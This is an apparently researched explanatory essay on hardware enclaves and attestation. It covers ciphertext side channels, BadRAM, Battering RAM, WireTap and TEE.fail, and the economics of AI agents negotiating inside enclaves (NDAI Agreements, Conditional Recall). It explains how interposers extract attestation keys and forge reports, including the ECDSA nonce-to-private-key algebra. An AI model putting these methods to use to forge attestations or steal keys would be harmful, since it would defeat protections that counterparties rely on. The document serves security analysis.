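Dropping the counters saved the work of storing and fetching them, but it let an observer recognise repeated values. Dropping the authentication codes saved memory, but the processor no longer detects changes to the ciphertext. An attacker can't choose what the altered block will decrypt to, but random errors can be enough, as Plundervolt showed with a single faulty signature. Wilke describes an experiment in which Buhren and colleagues attacked RSA this way, by changing ciphertexts under AMD's memory encryption. Dropping the tree saved the most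 memory traffic, but it let an attacker restore old data. TDX's optional authentication code doesn't prevent this, because it is stored in memory beside the data and an attacker can restore both.

Intel disclosed these limits. Johnson and colleagues list integrity and replay protection against hardware attacks as lost. In a note under their comparison, they add that the encryption protects against a hardware attacker only if the attacker sees each ciphertext once, and not while the system is changing the data. It therefore protects against the thief in AMD's threat model, who steals the memory chips, but not against a seller who can watch the memory bus for weeks.

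Intel replaced the tree's protection against software attacks with access rules. Server memory has spare bits for error correction, and the processor uses one of them to mark data that belong to an enclave. Other software that reads marked memory gets a fixed value instead of the ciphertext. If it writes there, the processor detects the change when the enclave next reads the data, and shuts SGX down. AMD's SEV-SNP keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page and blocks the hypervisor from writing to those pages, but it originally let the hypervisor read the ciphertext.

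These rules work only for requests that pass through the processor, and a device on the memory bus can bypass it. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) names deterministic encryption as a main root cause of the later bus attacks and considers it unrealistic to wait for a fix, because a fix would require new hardware. Intel has likewise indicated that an update can't change the memory encryption of existing processors.

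### Reading a secret without breaking the cipher

A signing routine may process a secret number four bits at a time, using the value of each piece to choose an entry from a table numbered 0 to 15. If it fetched only that entry, the address would reveal the piece. A constant-time routine instead reads all 16 entries every time and copies the one it needs into a single working slot, so the addresses on the bus are the same whatever the secret is.

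The contents of the slot are not. The slot has one address, so each of the 16 entries has exactly one ciphertext there. Suppose an observer has already recorded all 16, perhaps by watching the routine process a number that the observer knew. The routine now processes the secret 0011 1010 0011 0111:

| Ciphertext seen in the slot | Recorded earlier for entry | Piece of the secret |
|---|---|---|
| 9f… | 3 | 0011 |
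| 41… | 10 | 1010 |
| 9f… | 3 | 0011 |
| c8… | 7 | 0111 |

Recovering a 256-bit key takes 64 such matches. The observer can do this without learning the encryption key $K$, because the ciphertexts serve as labels. With client SGX's counters, the first and third ciphertexts would have differed, and neither would have matched a recording.

The example assumes that the table entries stay the same between runs and that the slot's contents reach memory. If the routine mixed fresh random numbers into the entries, the old recordings would be useless. But if the routine does not do this and the secret is an attestation key, the observer can sign any report.

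### CipherLeaks and Ciphertext Hiding

An attack of this kind on AMD's enclaves needed no device on the bus, because the hypervisor could read the ciphertext. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used this access in *CIPHERLEAKS* to steal private keys from OpenSSL, a very widely used cryptographic library. The keys came from its constant-time code for RSA and ECDSA, another common signature method.

When a virtual machine hands control to the hypervisor, the processor encrypts the machine's registers, which hold the values a program is working on, and saves them at a fixed address. Li and colleagues watched this area while the virtual machine started up. Because the start-up code is public, they knew what a register contained at certain moments and could record the matching ciphertext. For one register, they collected the ciphertext for every value from 0 to 128. OpenSSL used that register to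 pass along its private key in small pieces, and they interrupted the virtual machine at each piece to look up its value.

AMD responded with a firmware patch that combined the saved registers with a random mask before encrypting them, which protected only that area of memory. In 2022, *A Systematic Look at Ciphertext Side Channels on AMD SEV-SNP*, by Li, Wilke and colleagues, showed that ciphertext could leak secrets from any page, including the operating system's own data. Sometimes the attacker doesn't need recordings. Constant-time code often includes a step that either swaps two values or writes them back unchanged, depending on one secret bit, so an attacker can learn the bit by checking whether the ciphertext changed.

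Programmers can add the random masks themselves. *Cipherfix* (2022) does this automatically for the parts of a program that handle secrets, but the protected cryptographic code ran on average 2.4 to 17.5 times slower, depending on the level of security. That slowdown may be tolerable for computing a signature, but hardly for running a large AI model. Wilke also reports that Yuan and colleagues used ciphertext leaks to reconstruct neural networks and images and videos that such networks were processing. An AI agent that bargains in an enclave may therefore leak more than its cryptographic keys.

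AMD's broader remedy is Ciphertext Hiding, available on its Zen 5 server processors, which stops the hypervisor from reading a protected virtual machine's ciphertext. Intel's access rules already blocked such reads for SGX and TDX. Ciphertext Hiding leaves the encryption deterministic, so someone with a device on the memory bus can still see repeated ciphertexts.

CipherLeaks could have undermined an attested claim even though it did not expose AMD's attestation key, which stays in the Secure Processor. Suppose the bid checker generates a signing key when it starts, includes the public half in its attestation report and signs its answers with the private half. A seller who steals the private half can sign a "yes" that the program never gave. The buyer would find nothing wrong with the report, because it would be genuine.

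### BadRAM: a memory module that misstates its size

In December 2024 researchers disclosed *BadRAM*, an attack that forged AMD's attestation reports with about $10 of equipment (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025). Every memory module has a small chip that tells the computer how large the module is, and nothing authenticates this information. The researchers rewrote it so that the module appeared twice its real size.

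The processor then uses one more address bit than the module has. The module ignores the extra bit, so two addresses that differ only in that bit are aliases for the same physical memory. AMD's ownership table protects memory by address. If the table reserves one address for a virtual machine and leaves its alias to the hypervisor, the hypervisor can write to the virtual machine's memory through the alias.

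An attacker can forge a report by using the alias to restore old data. While a virtual machine is loading, the Secure Processor keeps its measurement in ordinary memory, encrypted with a key that lasts until the next restart. The attacker first loads the honest program and copies the encrypted measurement. The attacker then loads an altered program so that its measurement is stored at the same address, and replaces that measurement with the old ciphertext. The encryption has no freshness check, so the Secure Processor accepts the old measurement and signs a report for the honest program while the altered one is running.

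Without learning a signing key, a seller could load a bid checker that always returns yes and obtain a report with the honest checker's measurement, the buyer's nonce and a genuine AMD signature. In the researchers' demonstration, a virtual machine with a back door passed attestation, and its owner's next step was to send it the key to an encrypted disk.

The attack required access to the memory module only once, and software could do the rest. At least two modules on the market came with the size information unlocked, so an attacker might be able to change it without opening the case, although neither module fitted the test servers. This hardly matters when the seller owns the server, because the seller can open the case anyway.

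On Intel's client SGX, an alias revealed which 64-byte blocks the enclave was writing to, but the integrity tree kept the attacker from altering data or restoring old copies. Server SGX and TDX lack the tree. Intel had foreseen aliases when it removed the tree, so trusted code checks for them at start-up, before it enables the enclaves. With manipulated memory modules installed, the TDX machine did not start any enclaves.

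AMD learned of BadRAM in February 2024 and adopted a similar check. It issued firmware updates to cloud providers, according to Tom's Hardware's *BadRAM attack breaches AMD secure VMs using a Raspberry Pi Pico*. As with Intel's patches, the updates protect a buyer only if the verifier refuses reports from older firmware, because SEV-SNP reports from firmware without the fix deserve little weight.

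A check at start-up also can't find an alias that appears later. Wilke points to an interposer built by Hopkins and colleagues that could redirect accesses to an older type of memory while the machine was running. When researchers later reported such an attack on SEV-SNP, AMD replied in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it planned no mitigation.

### Why physical attacks still looked like laboratory work

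By the end of 2024, anyone who had read Intel's paper and the academic literature could have predicted that a device on the memory bus would recover keys from server enclaves. Few people treated this as a practical danger. Nobody had demonstrated it on current server memory, which is faster and harder to record. Lee and colleagues had needed a memory manufacturer's help to read addresses on a desktop computer. CipherLeaks and BadRAM cost far less to carry out, but they led to patches that seemed to fix the problem.

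The price of the equipment also discouraged people. Even BadRAM called $170,000 prohibitive and doubted that such equipment could keep up with the newest memory. That was only the list price of one commercial analyser, and nobody had shown that an attacker needed anything so capable. The price also offered little reassurance in a large negotiation. A seller who hopes to use a false rival bid in a $40 million sale could buy the analyser for less than half a percent of the sale price, or rent one for a month for the cost of a few hours of legal advice.

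Several blockchain projects nevertheless depended on the assumption. According to Chuang, Seto and colleagues, whose TEE.fail attack later brought the cost below $1,000, many of these networks let anyone join from anywhere by presenting a valid attestation report, so an operator could be a stranger with a server at home. They cite a paper by Secret Network, which runs confidential contracts in SGX, as arguing that physical attacks require a controlled laboratory and expensive equipment. All of Secret Network's validators, the machines that process its transactions, shared one master key, so a single dishonest operator with a working attack could expose every contract on the network.

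Phala Network offered tools for running ordinary applications inside TDX, and in 2022 published an explanation of why flaws in Intel's chips would not affect it. BuilderNet, which handled millions of dollars a month, used TDX to keep the operators who assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions from exploiting what they saw. These projects used enclaves so that nobody would have to trust the operator, but the vendors' threat model was based on the assumption that the operator would not tamper with the hardware.

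## Early 2025: a proposal to bargain inside enclaves, with a limit on the stake

In February 2025, two months after BadRAM became public, Stephenson and colleagues proposed in *NDAI Agreements* that inventors and investors let AI agents bargain for them inside enclaves. The name combines AI with NDA (non-disclosure agreement). Most of the paper is economic theory explaining why an inventor who would not disclose an invention to an investor might disclose it fully to an enclave. An appendix estimates that a secret spread across several large cloud companies could be worth about a billion dollars before the companies running the enclaves would do better to steal it. The same reasoning gives a far smaller limit for a machine that one of the negotiators owns.

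### Arrow's disclosure problem

The economist Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, described a paradox in the market for information. A buyer doesn't know what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then he has acquired it for nothing. Arrow suggests that buyers may fall back on what similar information was worth in the past, so an inventor with an unusually good idea gets an ordinary price. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, describe how the market can then collapse. The inventors with the best ideas refuse the ordinary price and leave, which lowers the average quality. Buyers then offer less, and more inventors leave, until nothing worth buying remains for sale.

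The law helps only in part. Arrow points out that it is hard to say where one piece of information ends and another begins, that using an idea reveals some of it, and that employees take what they know to their next employer. Suppose someone discovers that a certain metal resists high heat, and this leads another inventor to test related metals. The second inventor has used the discovery, but a patent system could hardly charge for that.

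Arrow saw some benefit in free copying. Once information exists, society gains most if everyone can have it for the cost of passing it on, but then nobody has much reason to pay for research. Bargaining in an enclave helps the inventor get paid, but it doesn't make the idea more widely available, and it keeps the idea secret if the talks fail.

### Bargaining with and without an enclave

Suppose an invention is worth $10 million to an investor with the money to develop it, but only $2 million to the inventor working alone. If the inventor explains the idea, the investor can use it without paying and keep the $10 million. The inventor foresees this and says nothing, so the inventor makes $2 million, the investor makes nothing, and they lose the $8 million they could have gained together.

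The inventor and the investor each have an agent in the enclave. The inventor gives its agent the full description of the invention, and the investor gives its agent a budget. The inventor's agent can explain everything, because the program releases only an agreed contract and deletes the rest.

The main theorem covers agents that do exactly what their principals would want, in an enclave that can secure any secret worth up to a limit $\Phi$. If the invention's value $w$ is at most $\Phi$, then in the only equilibrium the inventor discloses everything and the investor pays $\theta w$, where $\theta$ is the inventor's share. Both do better than they would without the enclave. In the example, an even split of the $8 million gain gives a price of $6 million, so $\theta$ is 0.6 and the investor keeps $4 million.

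In the proof, the investor can no longer take the idea without paying, so it can profit only from a deal. The inventor gains nothing by withholding part of the invention, because that leaves less to split. If its agent revealed only $8 million worth of the invention, the inventor could still make $2 million alone, leaving a gain of $6 million to split. The price would fall to $5 million.

For an invention worth more than $\Phi$, Stephenson and colleagues propose that the inventor disclose only as much as the enclave can secure. They argue that both sides still gain, although less than they could. This works only if the invention can be sold in pieces and the undisclosed part keeps its value for the inventor. A large software system might qualify, but a chemical formula probably would not.

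Agents also make mistakes. In one example, inventions are worth anything from 0 to 1, the inventor's share is 60%, and the investor's agent offers too much or too little at random. The inventor's agent refuses any underpayment, and a budget stops the investor's agent from paying more than the inventor's share of the most valuable possible invention. The investor loses money on average without the budget once errors can exceed 0.4, but breaks even with it when errors can reach 0.6. Stephenson and colleagues conclude that these two safeguards preserve most of the benefit. That conclusion seems generous, since half the errors are underpayments and each one stops a deal both sides wanted.

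The theorem also requires the inventor's agent to speak freely once it has a good attestation report, but Bottazzi and Park found that current language models don't reliably do so.

### Why not prove the claims one by one?

Cryptographers can avoid depending on a chip by using a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An inventor could prove that a machine lifts 10,000 pounds and burns very little petrol while keeping its design secret.

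Stephenson and colleagues object that the buyer has to know what to ask. In their example, a buyer who thinks he is getting a forklift receives an elephant. The elephant lifts 10,000 pounds and burns little petrol, but it needs 40 gallons of water a day and responds badly to neglect. An agent in an enclave can recognize the elephant immediately because it can inspect the whole invention.

Proving that something is possible can also give away too much. During the Second World War, confirmation that a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible would have saved a rival programme from many dead ends, even without any detail of how to achieve one. The enclave is meant to keep even this kind of confirmation from the investor if there is no deal.

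The rival bid from the first section is an easier case. The buyer of the company wants to know one fact, whether a genuine bid of at least $40 million exists, and can specify in advance what the program should check. The full inspection that *NDAI Agreements* proposes is more useful when the buyer doesn't yet know which facts matter. But it puts the inventor's whole secret inside the enclave, so a failure exposes all of it.

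### Forgetting as a bargaining tool

Deletion can help a negotiator who isn't selling an idea. In *Conditional Recall*, published in October 2025, Schlegel and Sun treat deletion as a general ability to forget on purpose while others watch, which they picture as a pill. Game theorists usually assume that players remember everything they have seen and done, which is reasonable for people, who can't choose what to forget. An AI agent could delete part of its memory, and an enclave could offer evidence of the deletion.

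One of their examples, which they credit to Wei Dai, has a shopkeeper who meets the same customer on two days. The customer would pay the same amount on both days, between 0 and 1, but the shopkeeper doesn't know how much. If the shopkeeper remembers the first day, a customer who buys reveals that he values the product highly and pays more on the second day, so some customers refuse a first-day price they would otherwise accept. In equilibrium, the shopkeeper charges 0.3 on the first day, then 0.6 to those who bought and 0.3 to those who didn't, and earns 0.45 on average. A shopkeeper who is known to forget can charge 0.5 on both days and earn 0.5 on average.

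The shopkeeper would earn even more by faking the forgetting. Customers who believed that the shopkeeper had forgotten them would behave as before. The shopkeeper could then offer a price of 0.25 on the second day to everyone who had refused 0.5. Half of them would accept, raising the average income to about 0.56. The customers could not detect the deception until they saw the second price.

In an example closer to an ordinary negotiation, a vendor asks $10,000 for a carpet that he values at $2,000. The buyer would pay up to $12,000 but offers $4,000. Normally each waits for the other to give in, because the longer somebody holds out, the more stubborn he appears. Schlegel and Sun construct an equilibrium in which the buyer takes the pill and keeps forgetting how long he has waited. The vendor can't appear stubborn to a buyer who won't remember the wait, so he accepts $4,000. A buyer's agent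 in an enclave could try the same tactic by deleting its record of the talks after every round.

Schlegel and Sun acknowledge that enclaves have been vulnerable, citing Foreshadow and other attacks, but their formal model assumes that forgetting never fails. A player who takes the pill can never recover what it forgot, and the other players always see that it took the pill. With an enclave, permanent forgetting depends on secrecy, and the other players' knowledge of it depends on an authentic attestation report. An operator with a stolen attestation key could sign a report for an agent that forgets while running one that remembers. In the carpet example, the vendor would then give in to a buyer who could still change his mind.

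### How Stephenson and colleagues set the limit

*NDAI Agreements* allows for failure through the limit $\Phi$. Its appendix assumes that several cloud companies protect the secret together. Each holds an encrypted share that is useless by itself, and any $k$ of them can combine their shares to recover the secret. The worked example has five companies and sets $k$ to three.

The calculation gives the enclaves no credit for resisting attack. Any $k$ providers can steal the secret if they agree to, and only the risk of getting caught deters them. If they succeed, they divide its value $w$ equally. Let $p_k$ be the chance that somebody detects the theft, and $C$ the penalty each provider then suffers. The theft doesn't pay if

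$$(1-p_k)\,\frac{w}{k} \le p_k\,C.$$

The left side is what a provider can expect to gain and the right side what it can expect to lose. Solving for $w$ gives the most valuable secret that the arrangement can protect:

$$w \le k\,\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}\,C.$$

A group of more than $k$ providers would have to split the same prize among more members and would be easier to notice. So if the providers can deter a group of $k$, they also deter any larger group.

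Suppose a single provider who breaks an enclave gets caught with probability $p$. If each of $k$ providers runs that risk independently, all of them escape with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of catching at least one is $p_k = 1-(1-p)^k$. The main text of *NDAI Agreements* instead gives $p^k$, the chance of catching all of them. That must be a slip, because it would make a large conspiracy safer for the conspirators than a small one. With the numbers below, that formula would put the limit under $3,000.

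The appendix uses a more general form,

$$p_k = 1-(1-p)^{k^\gamma},$$

where an exponent $\gamma$ above 1 means that conspiracies attract extra attention. More people know about them, and any one of those people might talk. Stephenson and colleagues set $p$ at 0.005 and $\gamma$ at 2. With three providers, $k^\gamma$ is 9 and the chance of detection is about 4.4%.

They assume that the penalty for a provider caught stealing is the loss of its entire enclave business. They take a forecast of $15 billion a year for the whole market, a profit margin of 25% and a discount rate of 10%, which makes the market worth $37.5 billion today. Dividing this among five providers gives a penalty of $7.5 billion each. The most valuable secret that enclaves can protect is then worth 0.138 times $7.5 billion, or about $1.03 billion.

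### Where the billion dollars comes from

Stephenson and colleagues call their assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and changing those assumptions changes the result a great deal. The paper gives only the first row of this table. The other two are new calculations from the same formula, with the same $p$ and $C$.

| Who has to take part in the theft | Chance of detection | Largest secret protected |
|---|---|---|
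| Three providers, whose conspiracy attracts extra attention ($\gamma = 2$) | 4.4% | About $1.03 billion |
| Three providers, each detected independently ($\gamma = 1$) | 1.5% | About $341 million |
| One provider | 0.5% | About $38 million |

When $p$ is small, the limit is roughly $k^{\gamma+1}\,p\,C$, so going from one provider to three multiplies it by about 27. One factor of three comes from dividing the prize, another from having three providers to catch, and the last from the assumption that conspiracies attract attention. Nobody has measured that last factor, and there is probably little data on cloud companies conspiring to break into their customers' enclaves.

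Dividing the prize is also questionable, because three providers who steal an idea can each keep a full copy of it. If each could earn the idea's full value, perhaps by using it in a different country, the limit would fall from $1.03 billion to about $346 million. In practice they would probably compete and earn less, which would put the limit between the two figures.

An AI agent also has to work with the secret, not just store it. Stephenson and colleagues intend something like secure multi-party computation, in which several machines compute on their shares without ever combining them. An engineer at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses enclaves, warns in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* (2026) that this slows the system and adds a lot of network traffic. Large language models already need a lot of computing power on one machine. Negotiators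 who want to avoid the delay may combine the shares in a single enclave and run both agents there. The provider of that enclave could then steal the secret without anyone else's help, and the relevant limit would be $38 million.

When asked whether people could trust a billion dollars to a decentralised network of enclaves, the same engineer answered, "No, but I believe we can get there." One reason is that adding operators strengthens some guarantees and weakens others. If ten operators run the same program, one honest operator can expose a wrong result, but if all ten hold the same secret, any of them can leak it. An inventor who hears that an enclave network has many independent operators should therefore ask whether each of them can see the whole idea.

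### A trillion-dollar version

Later in 2025, Shamis, Stephenson and Zhou reworked the limit for blockchains in *TEE-BFT* and arrived at about $1.19 trillion. They acknowledge that physical access is enough to extract an enclave's secrets, so their result also depends on deterrence. They add that a provider who wants to collude has to approach the others first and may get caught before stealing anything. They also expect conspirators to choose the providers with the least to lose, so the largest company in the group matters less than it might seem.

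The formula is otherwise the same, except that they divide by $\beta$, the fraction of the total value that thieves can take before somebody notices:

$$V \le \frac{k}{\beta}\,\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}\,C.$$

They set $\beta$ at 6%, the chance of detection at 15% and the penalty at $135 billion. The penalty is 18 times as large as in *NDAI Agreements*, the change in the chance of detection multiplies the limit by almost four, and the change in $\beta$ multiplies it by about 17. Together, these differences make the limit more than a thousand times as high.

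The 6% makes sense for the paper's case, in which someone secretly sees upcoming trades on a stock market. He can't take the value of the whole market at once. He has to profit trade by trade, and other traders become cautious when they notice something odd. But a thief who copies the description of an invention has the whole invention. With $\beta$ at 100%, the paper's other figures give a limit of about $71 billion.

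Even this needs very large providers. The $135 billion is what a company worth $1.8 trillion would lose if its share price fell 7.5%. For the limit to hold, at least three of the five providers must have that much to lose, and few cloud companies are close to that size. Shamis and colleagues think that deliberate theft would hurt a company more than the accidental breaches behind the 7.5% figure, and might send people to prison. That is plausible, but these penalties apply only if the theft is discovered.

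Their 15% chance of detection comes from an estimate that the authorities catch between 13% and 17% of price-fixing cartels each year. A cartel has to keep coordinating prices that its customers can see for as long as it wants to profit, whereas providers who steal an invention need to cooperate only once. Shamis and colleagues suggest that physical tampering and faulty attestations might leave more evidence than price-fixing does, but the Foreshadow attack left none in typical logs, so an inventor can't rely on finding such evidence.

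### When deterrence doesn't apply

A large cloud company has good reasons not to steal from its customers. The engineer at Ritual quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, arguing that one whistleblower would be enough to destroy a business worth billions. Fitting a device to a running server in a guarded data centre would involve several people, any of whom might report it. For an ordinary invention, held by a company that has no interest in it, the risk of exposure is probably a better reason for confidence than any of the dollar figures.

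A government can weaken that deterrent. The US government, for example, can demand a company's records through a national security letter, which usually forbids the company to tell its customer. It issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023. The engineer suggests that a state could combine what it gets from the cloud company with signing keys from the chip's vendor, although he concedes that this is speculative. A provider that obeys a secret legal order faces no penalty for it, so a large $C$ doesn't protect the inventor. Most sales of inventions won't interest a government, but some will, such as the sale of a weapons technology or a sale in which a foreign state is bidding.

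Deterring the providers also doesn't protect against outsiders. If all five companies use the same processor model, a single flaw might let an outsider into every enclave without any provider's cooperation. Using different makes of chip would help if they don't share the same flaws.

Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that their main model treats enclaves as fully secure and that side channels and other flaws could undermine it. They recommend adding legal liability for breaches, which would raise the penalty $C$. They also recommend proof of cloud, which Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* defines as cryptographic proof that an enclave runs on hardware in a known provider's infrastructure. They warn that agents may make larger errors with more complicated inventions, and that mistrust or cost may keep people from using the system.

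The location matters because the limit depends on who could steal the secret. Suppose the investor persuades the inventor to bargain on the investor's own server. The investor needs no accomplices to steal the secret and has no cloud business to lose. If its only penalty is a $10 million lawsuit, and its chance of getting caught is again 0.5%, then by the formula the enclave protects secrets worth up to about $50,000. An inventor with a more valuable secret should insist on a neutral provider.

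The seller with the $40 million bid presents a different problem, because it wants to make the buyer believe a false statement rather than steal a secret. Splitting a secret among five companies doesn't prevent this, since a forger needs only one working attestation key and can take it from its own server. The seller also risks the sale, a lawsuit and its reputation, rather than billions in cloud revenue. The billion-dollar limit therefore doesn't apply to a single report from the seller's own machine, because Stephenson and colleagues calculated it for companies that would lose their business if they cheated. The buyer could ask for the same check on machines at several independent providers, so that the seller would have to forge a report from each.

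## 2025 to 2026: cheap memory-bus devices forge attestations

At the start of 2025, no researcher had reported extracting an attestation key with a device on the memory bus. Between September 2025 and September 2026, four research projects built such devices for less than $1,000 each. Their attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap, TEE.fail and DDRop, all produced false attestations that would pass a counterparty's checks.

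Each attack needs an interposer and control of the server's software. Few people in a commercial data centre have both, but the seller with the $40 million rival bid already does because it owns the server.

### Battering RAM: an alias that appears after the check

BadRAM, the $10 attack from 2024, misstated a memory module's size so that two addresses led to the same physical memory. AMD responded by checking for such aliases when the server starts, and Intel already did so. Battering RAM, published on 30 September 2025, creates the alias later, using an interposer that costs about $50. While the server starts, the interposer passes every address to the memory module unchanged, so the check finds nothing. The attacker's software then switches the interposer to redirect some addresses to other parts of the memory. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), a paper about AMD's signing keys,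 confirms that the device evades alias checks that run only at start-up.

Battering RAM let an attacker read the memory of other enclaves on Intel's server version of SGX. Server SGX encrypts every enclave's memory with the same key, so the ciphertext depends only on the data and the address. An attacker can copy a victim's ciphertext through an alias, have their own enclave take over the same address, and write the ciphertext back. The processor then decrypts the victim's data for the attacker's enclave. In principle, the victim could be Intel's Quoting Enclave, which holds the attestation key.

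Under SEV-SNP, AMD gives each virtual machine its own encryption key, so this exchange doesn't work between two virtual machines. Battering RAM reuses BadRAM's method of restoring an old encrypted measurement after an altered program has loaded. The AMD Secure Processor then signs a report for the honest bid checker while the seller runs one that always answers yes. Requiring AMD's firmware fix for BadRAM doesn't protect the buyer, because the machine has the fix and passes its check.

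The device works only with DDR4, an older type of server memory. SecurityWeek reported at the time that the researchers believed a more advanced interposer might do the same on DDR5, its successor, because nobody had fixed the underlying weakness. A later attack, DDRop, does interfere with DDR5, but it uses another method because DDR5 sends commands in a different format that makes redirecting addresses impractical.

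### WireTap: working out a key from ciphertext

WireTap's interposer records memory-bus traffic without altering it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University built it from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000. They slowed down the DDR4 memory bus so their equipment could keep up, and repeatedly emptied the processor's cache so the enclave's data had to cross the bus. Within 45 minutes, they extracted the SGX attestation key from a machine with trusted status.

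WireTap reads a secret number from a signing routine by recognising repeated ciphertexts, as in the earlier example with 16 table entries. Intel calls the observer's list of known ciphertexts a dictionary.

That secret number is not the attestation key. Intel's enclaves sign with ECDSA, which uses a new random number $k$ for every signature. The signer multiplies a fixed point on a curve by $k$ to get a public number $r$. It then combines $r$ with the private key $d$ and with $z$, a hash of the document:

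$$s = k^{-1}(z + r\,d) \bmod n$$

The signature consists of $r$ and $s$, and $n$ is a public constant. The table lookups happen while the signer multiplies the point by $k$, so an observer with a dictionary can read off $k$ piece by piece. Anyone who knows $k$ and has the finished signature can rearrange the formula to get the private key:

$$d = r^{-1}(s\,k - z) \bmod n$$

As a toy example, let $n = 11$, $d = 7$, $k = 3$, $r = 5$ and $z = 4$, which gives $s = 2$. An observer who has learned that $k$ is 3 computes $2 \times 3 - 4 = 2$ and multiplies it by 9, the inverse of 5 modulo 11. The result is 18, which is 7 modulo 11, the private key $d$. Real keys are 256 bits long, but the calculation takes the same few steps. It needs only one signature, which a seller can get by asking its own server for an ordinary attestation report.

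The 45 minutes don't include building the device or developing the method. But the sale of a company takes weeks or months, so a seller with the equipment ready would have plenty of time to extract a key before the buyer asked for an attestation report.

The team tried the stolen key on three blockchain systems. On Phala and Secret Network, they used forged reports to obtain the keys that encrypt contract data, which let them decrypt that data across each network. Crust, a storage network, uses enclaves to check that its members hold the files they agreed to store. With the stolen key and a modified enclave, a member could fake these proofs of storage. Crust most resembles the rival bid, since in both cases an enclave's program is supposed to have checked a fact that the counterparty can't see.

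### TEE.fail: newer servers and a more powerful key

In its security notice, Intel ties Battering RAM and WireTap to its third-generation Xeon processors, which use DDR4. On 28 October 2025, Chuang and colleagues published TEE.fail, which extended WireTap to DDR5. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected. A buyer who responded to the first two attacks by accepting reports only from newer servers would have been protected for about a month.

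The cost was again under $1,000. Chuang and colleagues call the earlier figure of $170,000 "vastly overestimated" and write that hobbyists could build such an interposer with tweezers, a simple soldering iron and second-hand supplies. They recorded the traffic with outdated logic analysers (instruments that capture digital signals) that were not designed for this purpose.

Such cheap equipment can capture only a small part of the traffic. Intel requires at least eight memory modules before a server can use SGX or TDX. With DDR5, this gives 16 channels, and the analyser could follow one. Chuang and colleagues therefore worked out which addresses used which channel and changed the operating system to place the data they wanted on the channel they were monitoring. They also controlled the enclave's progress closely enough to match each recording to the right step of the program. An outsider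 who secretly attached the same device to somebody else's server, without controlling its software, would have captured mostly irrelevant data.

WireTap had extracted an attestation key. Chuang and colleagues recorded a single signing operation on a machine that Intel rated UpToDate and extracted its Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which is one level higher in Intel's chain. As far as they know, nobody had previously extracted an attestation key from a fully trusted TDX system.

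### What a stolen key allows

The Provisioning Certification Enclave normally certifies an attestation key belonging to Intel's Quoting Enclave. With the PCK, Chuang and colleagues could certify attestation keys they had made themselves and use them to sign any SGX or TDX report they liked. They needed no enclave and could sign on any computer.

Suppose the seller has done the same. The buyer sends a nonce and asks for proof of a rival bid of at least $40 million. Even with no rival bid, the seller can type the nonce, the measurement of the agreed bid checker and the answer "yes" into a report on a laptop and sign it. The report passes the buyer's checks from the first section: the signature leads back to Intel's root certificate, the nonce and measurement match, the report lists debugging as off, and the verifier returns UpToDate. The certificate also identifies the processor, but that processor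 is in the seller's server, where the buyer expects the bid checker to run.

The buyer gains little by sending an expert to inspect the server unless the expert arrives before the key is stolen. After that, the seller can remove the interposer, return the memory bus to its normal speed and put the server back into ordinary use.

TCB recovery is also much weaker against this attack than it was against Foreshadow. In 2018 Intel could patch the flaw and issue new keys, which Foreshadow could not extract from a patched machine. Intel can also issue a new PCK to a machine with DDR5 memory, but the seller can reattach the interposer and extract that key.

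TEE.fail achieved less on AMD's machines. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL's constant-time code in a virtual machine on a Zen 5 processor, despite Ciphertext Hiding, but they don't report extracting AMD's own attestation key.

The bid checker's design therefore matters on AMD hardware. A program that signs its answers with its own key is vulnerable to key theft, as it was with CipherLeaks. If the program instead puts a hash of each answer directly into the attestation report, it has no signing key to steal, and the AMD attack would not by itself let the seller forge an answer. Battering RAM would still threaten the buyer on an older machine, because it replaces the whole program.

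### Borrowed GPU attestations

An AI agent built on a large language model usually runs on a graphics processor (GPU) as well as an ordinary processor. Nvidia's confidential computing feature protects data on the GPU and produces a separate attestation for it. Anyone who wants to confirm that an AI service is private must therefore check two attestations, one from Intel or AMD for the virtual machine and one from Nvidia for the GPU.

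Chuang and colleagues found that they could present an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. This is a relay attack, because the attestation was genuine but described a GPU elsewhere. The verifier relies on an honest virtual machine to request an attestation from the GPU it is actually using. Once the researchers could forge the TDX report, they didn't need an honest virtual machine and could supply any GPU's attestation. They don't report extracting a key from an Nvidia chip, and the attack doesn't require one.

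They tested this on dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for TDX. They attacked two applications, one that hosts Jupyter notebooks for writing and running code and one that provides a chat interface for a language model. Both workloads passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any enclave protection. The forged TDX reports also undermined every other application that relied on dstack.

The chat interface resembles the agents that Stephenson and colleagues proposed for inventors. An investor who hosted such an agent could use a stolen PCK to forge the virtual machine's report and borrow a GPU attestation from a rented machine. The inventor's software would accept both, and the investor could read the whole conversation in plaintext. An inventor who asked for GPU attestation in addition to Intel's would gain little, because the GPU attestation adds protection only if Intel's is true.

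### BuilderNet and Secret Network

BuilderNet, which assembles Ethereum blocks, uses TDX to hide pending trades from its operators, because anyone who learns of a large purchase in advance can frontrun it by buying first and selling at the higher price that follows. Chuang and colleagues showed how a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets, which would let it frontrun trades undetected and at a profit.

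An operator who is also a party to the negotiation could abuse an enclave in a similar way. If a buyer's agent runs on the seller's server with a price limit of $50 million, a seller who can read the limit can refuse every lower offer without forging anything. The buyer may mistake this for tough bargaining.

On Secret Network, Chuang and colleagues read a private key directly from the memory of the network's own enclave and used it to obtain the master key that all the validators share. They deliberately did not use their stolen PCK, and they did not need to forge a report. The contracts completely lost their confidentiality, as in the WireTap attack. The network's digital currency had a total market value of $57 million.

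Protecting only the attestation keys would leave this second route open. Intel might rewrite its two helper enclaves so that their keys no longer leak, or move the keys away from the main processor as AMD does. That would make reports harder to forge, but an operator with an interposer could still attack the application's own secrets. An investor could hold a genuine report for a negotiating program and still recover keys that protect the inventor's messages, if the program used those keys in a routine that leaks to an observer on the bus.

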